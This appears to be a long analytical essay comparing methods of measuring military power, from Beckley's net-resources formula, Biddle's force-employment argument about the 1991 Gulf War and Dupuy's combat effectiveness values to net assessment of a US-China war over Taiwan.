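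Since GDP per person is GDP divided by population, the formula is the same as GDP² / population. A country's score therefore quadruples if its output doubles with no change in population, and halves if its population doubles with no change in output.

This formula doesn't subtract any costs. *Bread Before Guns or Butter* (Anders, Markowitz and Fariss, 2020) does, using *surplus domestic product*, which separates what a population needs for subsistence from what a state could spend on arms. The two methods can give conflicting results, as they do in the example above if subsistence costs 12 per person, the larger country has one unit of population and the richer one has a quarter of a unit.

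| | GDP | GDP per person | GDP × GDP per person | GDP minus subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger country | 20 | 20 | 400 | 8 |
| Richer country | 15 | 60 | 900 | 12 |
| Larger country, output up tenfold | 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 188 |
| Richer country, output up tenfold | 150 | 600 | 90,000 | 147 |

At low incomes both methods put the richer country ahead. After both economies grow tenfold, subsistence is such a small share of each that subtraction puts the larger country ahead, while Beckley's formula still gives the richer one 2.25 times the score. Beckley could correctly reply that welfare costs rise above subsistence as countries get richer, because people expect pensions and hospitals. But then the formula's accuracy for middle-income countries such as China depends on how fast those costs grow, which it doesn't measure.

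### China and Japan in the 1930s

Beckley uses the long rivalry between China and Japan as a case in which the country with more gross resources kept losing. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China's economy in 1937 was about 1.8 times the size of Japan's, but that Japan produced about four times as much per person. China was also ahead on CINC, but Beckley's formula puts Japan ahead by about 2.2 to 1.

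Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and 1932. It began a full invasion in July 1937 and held Beijing, Shanghai and Nanjing by the end of the year. Most Chinese were farmers with little to spare, and Chiang Kai-shek's government had spent years fighting warlords and communists. These high welfare and security costs left China with much less than its total output for fighting Japan.

The case fits the first months of the war better than the rest of it. China's government retreated inland and never surrendered, and a large part of the Japanese army was still stuck in China in 1945. China had outside help, but its huge territory and population also let it survive defeats that would have forced a smaller country to surrender. Beckley's formula counts a large population only as a burden, so it misses this advantage.

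### RAND's route from resources to combat skill

Income per person is a very rough guide to how well a country turns wealth into military power. Tellis and colleagues tried to examine that conversion directly. They wrote their framework for US Army intelligence, partly because some indices had ranked the Soviet Union as a significant power before it collapsed, and Iraq as one before it fought ineffectively.

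The framework begins with *national resources*, which are technology, enterprise, human resources, capital and physical resources. *National performance* then determines how much of these resources the country can use. It depends on the outside pressures the country faces, on how well its state can set goals and get society to carry them out, and on the ideas and ways of solving problems that guide its leaders and people. Two countries with equally good engineers may have very different armies if only one has a government that can tax its firms and organise a weapons programme.

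The same process repeats inside the armed forces. They receive *strategic resources*, such as budgets, recruits, bases, research institutes, arms factories and weapons. Their *conversion capability*, or what they do with these resources, depends on strategy, relations between soldiers and civilian leaders, contact with foreign armed forces, doctrine, training, organisation and the capacity to innovate. The result is *combat proficiency*, which the framework breaks down into specific skills in land, sea and air warfare that analysts can compare across countries.

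Beckley's formula takes a minute to compute from two numbers, while RAND's framework requires specialists who know the country well and produces a profile instead of a score. Tellis and colleagues meant it for studying a few important powers, one at a time, and ruled out any "automatic computation" of national power. An analyst explaining why a rich country's army is bad needs something like their framework, but it is of little use for comparing 150 countries since 1816.

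### A small place in the Lowy index

The Lowy Institute, whose Asia Power Index ranks 27 countries and territories, uses Beckley's formula for a narrow purpose. Its *What is Power?* applies the formula to forecasts of 2035 GDP, as part of a score for future resources. The forecasts use purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences between countries.

Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026) gives the formula a weight of 0.83 percent in a country's total score. That is a third of the 2.5 percent that Lowy Institute's *Economic resources 2035* (2025) gives to future economic resources. The formula can therefore change a country's overall score by at most 0.83 points out of 100. The United States led China by 5.3 points in the 2026 index, according to The Straits Times' *China closes military gap with US, upsetting Asia’s power balance* (2026).

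The institute measures present economic strength by combining plain GDP with technology, financial leverage and trade links. Global Times' *China narrows US lead in Asia power index* (2026) reports nearly equal scores of 86.7 for the United States and 86.1 for China. Shaw used Beckley's formula and historical GDP data to put the American lead at 4.7 to 1 in 2013, 4 to 1 in 2015 and 4.2 to 1 in 2018.

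### Objections to the formula

Wealth is only potential power. In the late 1930s the United States was far ahead on Beckley's formula but had a small army and needed years to build the forces that defeated Germany and Japan. The formula also misses sudden losses. Global Times reports that the American military lead in Asia shrank in the 2026 index because war had used up weapons and drawn forces to the Middle East. Running out of missiles hardly changes GDP per person, though it matters to a commander immediately. Beckley's defenders can fairly answer that a rich country can replace the missiles if the war lasts long enough.

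The formula also produces strange rankings. Around 2000 it put Japan and Germany ahead of Russia, China, Britain and France, which all had nuclear weapons. Lind (2024) addresses this by setting thresholds for both military spending and economic strength, based on the great powers of 1820 to 1990. Japan and Germany pass the economic test today, but Lind thinks they are unlikely to build the forces needed to pass the military one. The Lowy Institute scores nuclear deterrence separately. Both solutions are sensible, but the need for them shows that net resources alone are not an adequate measure of military power.

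Another complaint is that nobody has shown why size and wealth should count equally. Beckley's main defence is that the formula did better than GDP or CINC at identifying the winners of past wars and disputes. An analyst can also vary the weight on wealth by raising GDP per person to a power between 0 (plain GDP) and 1 (Beckley's formula). In the example of the larger and richer countries, the richer one leads at any power above about 0.26, but its lead shrinks from 125 percent at a power of 1 to 30 percent at 0.5.

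The choice of exchange rate matters even more because the formula squares GDP. China has about four times as many people as the United States. At PPP, its economy is roughly 30 percent larger, so its score is about 42 percent of America's. At market exchange rates, its economy is only about two thirds as large, and its score falls to a ninth of America's. A country's net resources pay for soldiers' wages and locally made weapons, which are better measured at PPP, and for imported parts, which are better measured at market rates.

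Even an exact ratio of net resources would not show how much weaker a rival can be and still compete. Layne reports that Beckley expects the United States to remain the only superpower for decades, and probably all century. Shaw accepts the formula but rejects this conclusion, because Japan in the Second World War and the Soviet Union in the Cold War were serious rivals with far smaller net resources. Both concentrated on their own regions, and Japan made its people accept severe hardship to supply its forces. Lind notes that Soviet GDP peaked at about 44 percent of America's. The Soviet population was somewhat larger, so by the formula Soviet net resources were then about a sixth of America's.

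China had reached 24 percent by 2018, on Shaw's figures, and could reach about 80 percent by 2040, on OECD forecasts. Those forecasts only extend current trends, and Shaw thinks they may be too high for China.

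## How forces fight: doctrine, tactics and unit skill

Force scores and net resources both measure what a country can bring to a war. Other scholars think these totals mean little unless one knows how the country's army fights, because the same tank may be very hard to destroy in one army and an easy target in another. Stephen Biddle developed the best-known version of this view.

### The modern system

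Biddle argues that by 1914, machine guns and artillery could destroy almost any mass of troops crossing open ground, and that later weapons have mostly increased the distance at which exposure is fatal. An army therefore has to move and fight while showing itself to the enemy as little as possible. European armies had worked out how to do this by 1918, and Biddle calls their methods the *modern system*.

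Soldiers in a small unit use cover, such as a ditch that stops bullets, and concealment, such as a wood that hides them. They disperse so that one shell can't kill many of them. Some fire at the defenders to keep their heads down (suppression) while others move. Small groups pick their own routes because ground that hides one squad may expose the next. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together because each can deal with threats the others can't.

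Similar ideas apply to a whole front. A defender arranges its positions in depth, so an attacker who breaks through the first line meets another. The defender also keeps reserves to send wherever the main attack comes. An attacker thins out its troops in quiet sectors to concentrate them in one place, as Germany did in the Ardennes in 1940.

All this is hard to do. Dispersed troops are difficult to command, so sergeants and lieutenants have to make decisions themselves. Artillery has to keep firing until just before its own infantry arrives, and a one-minute mistake can kill those soldiers.

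Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argued that new weapons make an unskilled army much weaker but change little between two skilled ones, because they make mistakes more dangerous. A poorly hidden position is a modest problem against attackers on foot whose light machine guns are effective to less than 100 metres. It is more serious against tanks that can hit it from 500 to 1,000 metres in daylight. Against tanks with guns effective at 3,000 metres and thermal sights, which detect heat through darkness and dust, the defender can lose the whole unit. But a thermal sight can't detect a tank that is properly hidden below ground level, and even the best tank round can't get through enough solid earth to reach it.

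### Forecasting the 1991 Gulf War

The war over Kuwait is Biddle's main evidence. Iraq occupied the country in August 1990, and the United States assembled a coalition to drive it out. That November the Pentagon estimated that Iraq had 450,000 troops, 3,600 tanks and 2,400 artillery pieces in and around Kuwait, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Iraq's army had also just fought an eight-year war against Iran.

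Several scholars from the NATO debate made forecasts, as did the armed forces and Trevor Dupuy. The table combines figures from the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* and *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (both 2016).

| Forecaster | Basis | US killed and wounded | US killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command medical staff, December | Not published | 20,000 | 7,000 |
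| Army personnel planners, February | Not published | 20,000 in the first five days | Not given |
| Epstein | Adaptive dynamic model | 3,000 to 16,000 | 1,049 to 4,136 |
| Dupuy, plans with a ground attack | Combat model and past losses | 2,422 to 11,290 | 564 to 2,068 |
| Posen | Losses in Normandy and two Arab-Israeli wars | 4,000 to 10,000 | 1,000 in the lower case |
| Mearsheimer | Comparison of the two forces' quality | Not given | Under 1,000 |
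| Result | | About 615 | 148 |

The Coalition bombed for 38 days and then needed only four days of ground fighting. Biddle puts its combat deaths at 240 out of 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory was more than ten times as high.

Mearsheimer, the one scholar who relied on judgement about quality instead of a calculation, did best. His forecast was easier to satisfy because he gave only an upper limit, which 900 deaths would have met as well as the actual 148. According to Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam*, nearly all the other scholars correctly predicted a short, decisive war, and their casualty estimates were generally closer than the Pentagon's.

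Some of the error came from the troop counts. Dupuy assumed that 480,000 Iraqis would face 435,000 Coalition ground troops. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016), Iraq had only about 336,000 troops there in January, because many units were understrength and many soldiers were on leave. Desertion and bombing cut that to between 200,000 and 220,000 by the time the ground attack began, and the Coalition had about 540,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds Iraq Troop Strength Overestimated* (1992) describes a congressional study that thought the Iraqi number might have been as low as 183,000. So Dupuy expected the Coalition to be slightly outnumbered, when it actually outnumbered the Iraqis by about two and a half to one.

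### Why Iraq lost so badly

Epstein's explanation after the war was that "the Iraqis didn't resist," as he told the Los Angeles Times (1991). The political scientist John Mueller took a similar view in *The Perfect Enemy* and complained that well-known accounts of the American success hardly mentioned Iraqi morale.

This was true of the conscripts near the border, who surrendered in large numbers, but Biddle argues that it was not true of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. On 26 February three American cavalry troops, units of 20 to 30 armoured vehicles each, ran into a larger Guard brigade at a map line called 73 Easting. The Iraqis fired back and later counterattacked in the dark. They lost 113 armoured vehicles, and their fire destroyed one American vehicle and killed one soldier. Biddle estimates that at least 600 Iraqi tanks fought back over the whole war, more than the German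 army had in Normandy in July 1944.

Better technology is the most popular explanation. In an essay reprinted in the Dupuy Institute's *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (2018), Dupuy described "technocrats" who credited command of the air, stealth aircraft, guided missiles and electronics, and who thought these had made Iraq's experience against Iran irrelevant. By Biddle's figures, bombing destroyed about 48 percent of Iraq's tanks in the area and nearly 60 percent of its artillery. But the Guard lost less than 24 percent of its tanks, and about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived in total.

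In the 1991 Gulf War, the Coalition units with the best equipment did not suffer the fewest losses. The US Marines mainly had M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, without thermal sights or modern armour, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its M1A1s. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, visiting units with M1A1s almost always lose to a resident force that simulates Soviet T-72s. The resident force knows the ground very well, but its record is still hard to explain if the M1A1 made the 1991 war so one-sided.

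Some of the most lopsided battles were between forces of similar size, so the Coalition's numbers don't explain the outcome either. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked a Republican Guard brigade of about equal strength in prepared positions and destroyed its armour in 40 minutes without losing anyone.

Biddle doubts that superior skill alone explains the Coalition's low loss rate. The Israelis in 1967 and the British fighting Italy in North Africa in 1941 also had much better troops than their opponents, yet their loss rates were at least ten times the Coalition's. He argues that skill and technology multiplied each other's effects.

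The Republican Guard made basic mistakes at 73 Easting. Its crews parked their tanks on the surface behind piles of loose sand. American rounds went through the sand, and the piles showed exactly where the tanks were. The Guard's forward observation posts gave no warning of the attack. After weeks of bombing, many crews had learned to leave their tanks and take shelter when they heard explosions, so some were probably away from their tanks when the American tanks opened fire. Air power therefore had a benefit that can't be measured by counting bombed tanks.

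The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation. Biddle ran the simulation, changing one or two conditions at a time. The attackers had 68 armoured vehicles.

| Iraqi positions | Iraqi warning | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | None | Thermal sights and control of the air | 2 |
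| Good | None | Thermal sights and control of the air | 5 |
| Poor | Given | Thermal sights and control of the air | About 2 |
| Good | Given | Thermal sights and control of the air | Almost 50 |
| Poor | None | Control of the air only | 16 |
| Poor | Given | Control of the air only | 39 |
| Poor | None | Neither | 40 |

With both advantages, the Americans could exploit either mistake, so correcting only one barely helped the Iraqis. Correcting both cut Iraqi losses from 86 vehicles to about 30, and the loss ratio from 43 Iraqi vehicles per American vehicle to about 0.6. Because neither side's weapons had changed, a force score would have been identical in both runs, and no fixed weight for an M1A1 could have been right in both.

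The thermal sights saved 14 American vehicles when the Iraqis made both mistakes and 37 when the Iraqis had warning but poor positions. In another run, the American formation was strung out, as a badly trained unit's might be. American losses rose from 2 vehicles to more than 25, even though the Americans kept all their technology and the Iraqis made both mistakes.

These results come from one battle, fought in a sandstorm that made thermal sights unusually valuable. The good Iraqi defence is also an extreme case. Biddle (1997) explains in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that it combines Iraqi equipment with American-quality skill in everything. The simulation makes it plausible that skill and technology interact, but it can't show that a somewhat better Iraqi army would have done much better.

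In the 1997 paper, Biddle replied to several critics, including Daryl Press, who argued that technology and skill were each enough to win decisively. Press cited Burqan, where Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without loss, and Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi tanks failed to get through the M1A1's armour even at close range. Biddle answered that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. He added that at Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 T-72s scored no more than 11 hits, yet the Iraqis destroyed four M1A1s.

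Press and Biddle disagree partly over what needs explaining. Press wanted to know why the Coalition won so easily, and Biddle wanted to know why its losses were lower than any comparable attacker's. Press may well be right that either advantage would have produced an easy victory. Biddle better explains the record low losses, which the forecasters had got so wrong.

Biddle's argument implies that the Gulf War is a poor guide to how large a force other wars require. A force the size of the 1991 Coalition might be too small against a skilled enemy and larger than necessary against another unskilled one.

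### Dupuy's attempt to put a number on skill

If skill matters this much, a planner would like to measure it. Dupuy, whose formula Mearsheimer had used to defend the 3:1 rule, tried to infer it from the results of battles. The *combat effectiveness value* (CEV) compares how well a side did with how well it should have done given its weapons and circumstances:

CEV of side 1 = (R₁ / R₂) ÷ (S₁V₁ / S₂V₂)

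S is a side's force score, covering its troops and weapons. V adjusts that score for factors such as terrain and whether the side is defending. R scores the result from casualties, ground gained and how far the side accomplished its mission. A CEV above 1 means the side did better than expected from its strength.

Geldenhuys and Botha, in *A Note on Dupuy's QJM and New Square Law*, work through the Battle of Talana in 1899, in which British troops drove Boer forces off two hills in Natal. The British had a force score of 26,916 and the Boers 8,056. The Boers were defending good ground, so their V was 1.5753, against 0.9017 for the British. Multiplying each force score by V gives about 24,270 for the British and 12,690 for the Boers, a British advantage of 1.91 to 1. The British result score was 7.16 and the Boers' was 3.00, a ratio of 2.39 to 1. Dividing 2.39 by 1.91 gives the British a CEV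 of 1.25, and the Boers' is the inverse, 0.80.

The British suffered more than twice as many casualties as the Boers and failed to follow up their success. They scored well partly because taking the hills was their mission, so an analyst who gave more weight to casualties might have rated the Boers the better troops. Niklas Zetterling, a Swedish military historian, objected to the mission score because a good unit can fail if its orders are unrealistic. Lawrence (1997), in *Response To "CEV Calculations in Italy, 1943"*, agreed that the score was "very fuzzy" but had no good replacement for it.

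Dupuy's most controversial finding was that German troops in the Second World War fought better than the Americans and British. The Dupuy Institute puts their average superiority at about 23 percent across 81 engagements, nearly all in Italy and northwest Europe. Zetterling found that Dupuy's researchers had credited the Germans with about twice as much artillery as they had in the Italian battles of September and October 1943. Correcting this would make the Germans look even better, since they achieved the same results with fewer guns. But Lawrence pointed out that German reports left out lightly wounded men whom the Allies would have counted, so the Germans' real losses were higher than Dupuy thought. Any error in the strength or casualty figures appears in Dupuy's combat effectiveness value (CEV) as a difference in skill.

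A deeper problem is circularity. If an analyst calculates a force's skill from the result of a battle, that figure can't then explain the result. In *The First Test of the TNDM Battalion-Level Validations*, Lawrence describes a First World War fight in which a later version of Dupuy's model wrongly predicted that the defender would win. When Lawrence ran it again with a German CEV of 1.9, the model correctly produced a draw, but an analyst who is free to choose the CEV can correct almost any wrong prediction.

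Geldenhuys and Botha found a second kind of circularity. In Dupuy's equations, a side's predicted strength already includes its CEV, so the CEV is defined partly in terms of itself. Taken literally, those equations give the Boers a CEV of 0.93 at Talana. The formula above is the correction Geldenhuys and Botha proposed, but it still infers skill from the outcome.

Dupuy's supporters can answer the charge of circularity if combat effectiveness values (CEVs) from past battles predict new ones, which requires an army's skill to stay fairly constant. Hartley, Keith Posen and colleagues (1991) tested this in *Forecasting Relative Combat Effectiveness*, written for Marshall's Office of Net Assessment. Germany's average CEV against Russia was 3.15 in the First World War and 2.85 in the Second. Against Britain it was 1.22 and 1.54. Against the United States, however, it rose from 0.49 to 1.23, so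 an American planner who relied on the first war would have greatly underestimated the Germans in the second. Hartley and colleagues suggest that the Germans were demoralised by 1918 while the Americans were fresh. That is plausible, but it means that CEV measures an army's fatigue as well as its skill.

Hartley and colleagues then looked for peacetime statistics that could predict CEV. Measures of industrialisation fitted best, and implied an American advantage over the Soviet Union of about 1.75 to 1. But the team tested 33 statistics against only eight average CEVs, two of which compared Germany with itself. With so few cases, some statistics would fit well by chance, and the team presented the work only as a feasibility study.

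Dupuy's formula also doesn't fit neatly into Biddle's division of theories into numbers, technology and force employment, because it multiplies all three together. The Dupuy Institute questioned whether these were the only ways to assess military power, though it didn't propose another. Its doubts are reasonable. Biddle's scheme puts Lanchester's equations under technology, although the square law gives more weight to numbers than to quality, and his own account of the Gulf War relies on both technology and force employment. The categories are more useful as factors that one theory can combine than as labels for rival theories.

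### Why some armies stay unskilled

Some of the Iraqi mistakes at 73 Easting would have been easy to avoid, and one might expect an army that had fought for eight years to have learned how. A one-word radio message from an outpost would have warned the main force. Biddle adds that commanders can agree in advance to treat silence from an outpost as a warning.

Rulers may have good reasons to keep their officers weak. The modern system needs junior officers who act without waiting for orders, and commanders who trust one another and can move troops quickly, all of which would also help officers overthrow a government. James Quinlivan's "Coup-Proofing" (1999) describes how rulers in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia protected themselves. They gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of loyal communities, built second armies to balance the regular one, and set up several security agencies to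 watch everyone, including each other. Iraq's Republican Guard began as a force to protect the regime.

Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) traces how Saddam Hussein's control over his officers affected the way Iraq fought Iran. Early in the war, Saddam promoted officers for loyalty, limited realistic training, kept decisions at the top and discouraged commanders from sharing information. His army performed badly despite having plenty of modern weapons. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he loosened these controls for the Republican Guard and some other units, which began to rehearse large attacks. They retook Faw in less than two days in April 1988. Better tactics were not the only cause, since Iran was exhausted by then and Iraq used chemical weapons. But the improvement came too quickly for national culture or education to explain it.

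Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt (2011) similarly found that in wars between states from 1967 to 1999, the more a state had done to prevent coups compared with its opponent, the worse its ratio of losses tended to be.

This research helps analysts avoid Dupuy's circularity, because they can often see before a war who gets promoted, whether a ruler keeps a second army and whether units train together. These signs don't provide a number for an equation, and analysts still have to judge them against a particular opponent. For example, the Guard divisions that lost badly in 1991 came from the force that had improved most against Iran.

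## Net assessment of a particular contest

A single score for the strength of Iraq's Republican Guard would have misled a planner about how it would fare against at least one of its two main opponents, Iran and the United States. Some analysts conclude that countries have no general level of military power, and that one can only assess a contest between particular opponents in one place over one period. This kind of assessment is called *net assessment*.

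### Marshall's argument

Marshall set out much of the reasoning in his 1966 paper. He thought a useful estimate of a country's power needed three things: a description of its own forces, a description of its opponent's, and some way of calculating how the two would fare in specified contingencies, or possible wars. The analyst has to say where each war takes place and how it starts. A table of weapons describes the forces on both sides but provides no way to calculate how they would fare.

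The calculation still doesn't produce a single number. Marshall considered the Pentagon's cost-effectiveness studies the most sophisticated estimates of the time, because they tested alternative American forces against a range of possible wars. Suppose one force has an 80 percent chance of winning in Europe and a 40 percent chance in Asia, while another has a 60 percent chance in both. If the two wars are equally likely and equally important, the forces tie. A planner who gives more weight to Europe should choose the first force, and one who gives more weight to Asia should choose the second, but Marshall pointed out that these weights are subjective.

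Adding up the forces of an alliance causes similar problems. Allies train and supply their troops differently and may have different aims in a given war, so they will not coordinate as well as a single country's forces would. Marshall thought predicting how alliances would behave was far beyond anyone's ability.

Marshall was almost as doubtful about predicting what a single government would do. He and his colleague Joseph Loftus reconstructed how Soviet forces had developed from 1945 to the early 1960s, and their findings contradicted analysts' usual assumption that the Soviet Union bought the weapons its doctrine called for. The Soviet Union started nearly all its revolutionary programmes, including atomic weapons and missiles, under Stalin, when its military journals showed little new thinking about doctrine. Debate was much livelier in the mid-1950s, but the forces changed very little.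 Marshall suspected that a Soviet tank marshal who argued against spending on rockets was mainly speaking for the tank forces.

An assessor has to understand how the parts of an opponent's military compete for money. Most of a defence budget follows from earlier decisions, so forecasts are feasible for four or five years. Marshall thought nobody understood military organisations well enough to forecast further ahead.

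### How an assessment proceeds

The Pentagon set up its Office of Net Assessment in 1973, with Marshall as director. The director's job is to compare the standing, trends and future prospects of American military capabilities with those of other countries, to identify threats and opportunities (Department of Defense, 2026). A possible war over Taiwan illustrates this kind of comparison.

A net assessment starts with an objective, a place and a period. To conquer Taiwan, China would have to land an army and keep it supplied, while the United States would only have to prevent this. Heginbotham, Nixon and colleagues (2015) point out in the RAND study *The U.S.-China Military Scorecard* that China would need the advantage in nearly every kind of operation at once, and the United States in only a few. If China aimed to blockade Taiwan instead, it would only have to keep cargo ships out, so the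 same two forces would need a new assessment.

The assessor then works out how each side would probably fight. American air power near Taiwan depends on a few bases, so China has good reason to attack them early. But armies don't always follow the plan that suits them best. Analysts who assumed Russia would follow its own doctrine in 2022 were wrong, so it is safer to consider several plans for each side.

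The assessor next looks for asymmetries and weak points. Marshall complained of a "symmetry syndrome" in which a country responds to enemy bombers by buying more bombers instead of air defences. He thought armed forces liked matching the enemy partly because it let them concentrate on protecting their budgets and careers in peacetime. One asymmetry to look for is a cheap weapon that forces an expensive response. Semafor's *‘We’re not keeping up’*, published in March 2026 during the war with Iran, describes the United States and its allies firing million-dollar missiles at drones that cost $20,000. If every missile hits, the defender spends 50 times as much as the attacker for each drone it shoots down.

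Trends matter because a government can often still do something about a worsening balance. To measure them, the assessor has to apply the same method to several years, changing only the forces.

Finally, the assessor estimates how each side sees the balance. Deterrence depends on what the other side's leaders believe, and they may judge the balance by measures the assessor considers foolish. Heginbotham and colleagues worried that Chinese leaders might come to think they could keep the United States out of a regional war. Leaders who held this belief might attack even if the United States would eventually win.

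In "Toward Better Net Assessment" (1988), the political scientist Eliot Cohen argued that scholars who were optimistic about the NATO balance paid too little attention to Soviet aims and military thinking, and to whether NATO's governments would act together and in time. The criticism fits Mearsheimer's use of the 3:1 rule better than it fits Posen's model, which at least let users choose when each side's divisions arrived. But those dates depended on politics that no combat model covered.

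### RAND's scorecard for China and the United States

The RAND study was an unusually thorough attempt to do this in public. It compared the two countries in ten kinds of operation in 1996, 2003, 2010 and 2017, using projections for 2017. The comparisons covered two hypothetical wars: a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, about 160 kilometres from China's coast, and a campaign over the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, about 940 kilometres from it.

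Four of the ten scorecards covered air and missile warfare: Chinese attacks on American air bases, the fight for control of the air, American flights into Chinese airspace, and American attacks on Chinese air bases. Two covered each side's ability to sink the other's ships. The rest covered each side's attacks on the other's satellites, cyberwarfare, and whether each country's nuclear forces could survive a first strike.

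The team modeled the fighting for most of these, in some cases with modified versions of Lanchester's equations. They then rated nine of the scorecards on a five-step scale, from a major American advantage through rough parity to a major Chinese one. A side had the advantage if it could achieve its main objectives soon enough to matter while its opponent would struggle to do so. The ratings mostly cover the first three weeks of a war.

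China gained in most areas. Its military spending grew by an average of 11 percent a year after inflation from 1996 to 2015, reaching about seven times its initial level, while the American budget grew by 57 percent.

China had only a handful of conventionally armed ballistic missiles in 1996 and about 1,400 by 2015. A typical missile in the 1990s missed by hundreds of metres, while the best missiles in 2015 missed by only five or ten. In the models, even a fairly small number of accurate missiles could close Kadena, the nearest American air base to the Taiwan Strait, for several critical days, and a sustained attack might close it for weeks. A count of fighters would not reflect the closure, because it would still include the fighters at the base.

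At sea, China's modern diesel submarines increased from 2 in 1996 to 37 in 2015. The number of chances they would get to attack an American aircraft carrier rose about tenfold between 1996 and 2010. China was on course to double the capacity of its landing ships by 2017. But an invasion fleet remained vulnerable, since American submarines alone could destroy almost 40 percent of it in seven days. The team thought such losses would severely disrupt the landing force.

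The scorecards for space and nuclear weapons show that totals can be a poor measure of capability. The United States had 526 working satellites in early 2015 and China had 132. But American forces depended heavily on theirs, and there were few of some important types, with only four imaging satellites in low orbit. The United States was also projected to have at least 13 times as many nuclear warheads as China in 2017, but no foreign leader could be confident of destroying China's whole arsenal in a first strike, either then or in 2010.

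### What distance changed

The two scenarios gave very different results, although the same two countries were fighting with forces from the same years.

| Operation | Taiwan | Spratly Islands |
|---|---|---|
| Winning control of the air within seven days, 2017 | The United States probably could not find enough bases for the fighters it needed | It needed about half as many fighters |
| Flying into Chinese airspace | The American ability to do this at little risk fell significantly after 1996 | The American ability remained much stronger |
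| Closing Chinese runways by air attack | Closed for an average of eight hours in 1996, and two to three days in 2010 and 2017 | All relevant bases closed for the first week in all four years |

China could use 40 air bases from which fighters could reach Taiwan without refuelling, but far fewer were within reach of the Spratlys. In the Spratly case, the United States could therefore concentrate its scarce stealth aircraft and long-range missiles on fewer targets, most of them closer to the coast. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance, since the number and location of the targets changed too. That hardly matters to a commander, because distance and targets would also change together in a real war.

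Heginbotham and colleagues concluded that China was not close to matching the United States overall but did not need to match it to dominate the area around its own coast. American forces were still substantially better, man for man and system for system. But China could operate from large, fairly safe areas at home and put more of its resources into combat forces, while the United States had to support its forces across an ocean and had commitments elsewhere. The team expected the area of American dominance to shrink over the following 5 to 15 years but thought the United States would probably still win a long war almost anywhere in the region.

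The runway figures are an exception to the general trend. American attacks became more effective even as Chinese defences improved, largely because guidance kits had turned ordinary bombs into precision weapons and the United States had more missiles it could fire from a distance. A count of aircraft could miss this improvement, because the planes carrying these weapons could be the same ones listed in a 1996 yearbook.

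### What has changed since

*The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), a later public study of the Taiwan case, shares an author with RAND's scorecard. For the study, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran a war game 24 times in which China invades Taiwan in 2026. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Most of the aircraft were on the ground when Chinese missiles hit them.

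That fits RAND's warning about Kadena. But the two studies can't be combined to measure any change in the balance, because one is a war game played by people and the other is a set of separate models. The game also gave Japan an important role, which the scorecard's ratings of American and Chinese forces did not.

The 2026 war with Iran changed the balance more directly. Semafor reports that the United States moved scarce, expensive weapons out of Asia to fight it. RAND's results for attacks on Chinese air bases had depended on a limited stock of long-range missiles, and the team had warned that a longer war might go differently. A count of all US weapons would fall by the number fired in the Middle East but would still include those only moved there. An assessment of the first three weeks of a war over Taiwan would exclude both, since neither would be available.

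### Plans that budgets don't show

An *operational concept* is a plan for how different forces would work together in a campaign. Bowers and Hiim (2026) argue against counting ships and comparing budgets because much of the competition between China and the United States is between their operational concepts. Each side looks for a way to defeat the other's plan, and the other then changes its plan.

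China, for example, built accurate missiles to keep American aircraft on the ground by attacking their bases. The United States can respond by spreading its aircraft over more bases, building hardened shelters and repairing runways faster. None of these measures adds an aircraft to the fleet, and some would be hard to find in a defence budget, but they could determine how many aircraft take off. Heginbotham and colleagues also recommended considering an "active denial" strategy, in which American forces would absorb the first attacks from positions further away and then fight their way back. That strategy makes long-range missiles more valuable and reduces the value of fighters that have to operate from Kadena.

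Conversely, a country can own the right equipment but have no good plan for using it. Early reports from the Iran war suggested that Iran had damaged two American radar installations worth half a billion dollars each. Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, told Semafor that the radars had no air defences around them, and took this as evidence that planners had not thought through what Iran could do.

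But a concept on paper may have little effect on what a military does. In Marshall's history of the Soviet forces, the years of greatest doctrinal debate were not the years of greatest change. A published Chinese or American concept is better evidence if the military is also buying what the concept requires and practising it. To find that out, an analyst has to go back to some of the budgets and inventories criticised in the argument.

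### Can anyone check the judgement?

Anyone with the data can recalculate CINC and get the same answer, but two teams of net assessors might choose different wars, plans and weak points and reach opposite conclusions. These choices also give assessors many opportunities to reach the conclusion they know a minister or general wants to hear.

Secrecy makes this worse. The New York Times (2025) quotes Cohen as saying that much of the Office of Net Assessment's work was highly classified and that some studies had only one or two readers. The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* contends that Marshall's record was much more mixed than his admirers admit, and that he consistently hedged. In 1999, after almost 20 years of studying how new technology might transform war, he wrote that no analytic framework yet existed for judging the effect of information warfare. That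 was honest, but consistent hedging makes his judgments hard to prove wrong.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, defends the office by pointing to its early warning about China. After the Cold War, when most people in Washington expected China to become a responsible member of the international order, the office's analysts concluded that China meant to build forces that could overturn that order. This was an impressive judgement, but it is one success that a defender picked out afterwards, and outsiders can't compare it with the office's full list of predictions.

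Net assessment doesn't have to be secret. RAND's team used only public data and methods, tried a range of values where they were unsure what a weapon could do, and used the same method for all four years. A critic who thinks Chinese missiles are less accurate than the team assumed can change the accuracy figure and see whether Kadena stays open. The team considered the approach particularly good at showing the direction and speed of change. That seems right, because an assumption that is wrong in the same way every year distorts a trend less than it distorts a single result.

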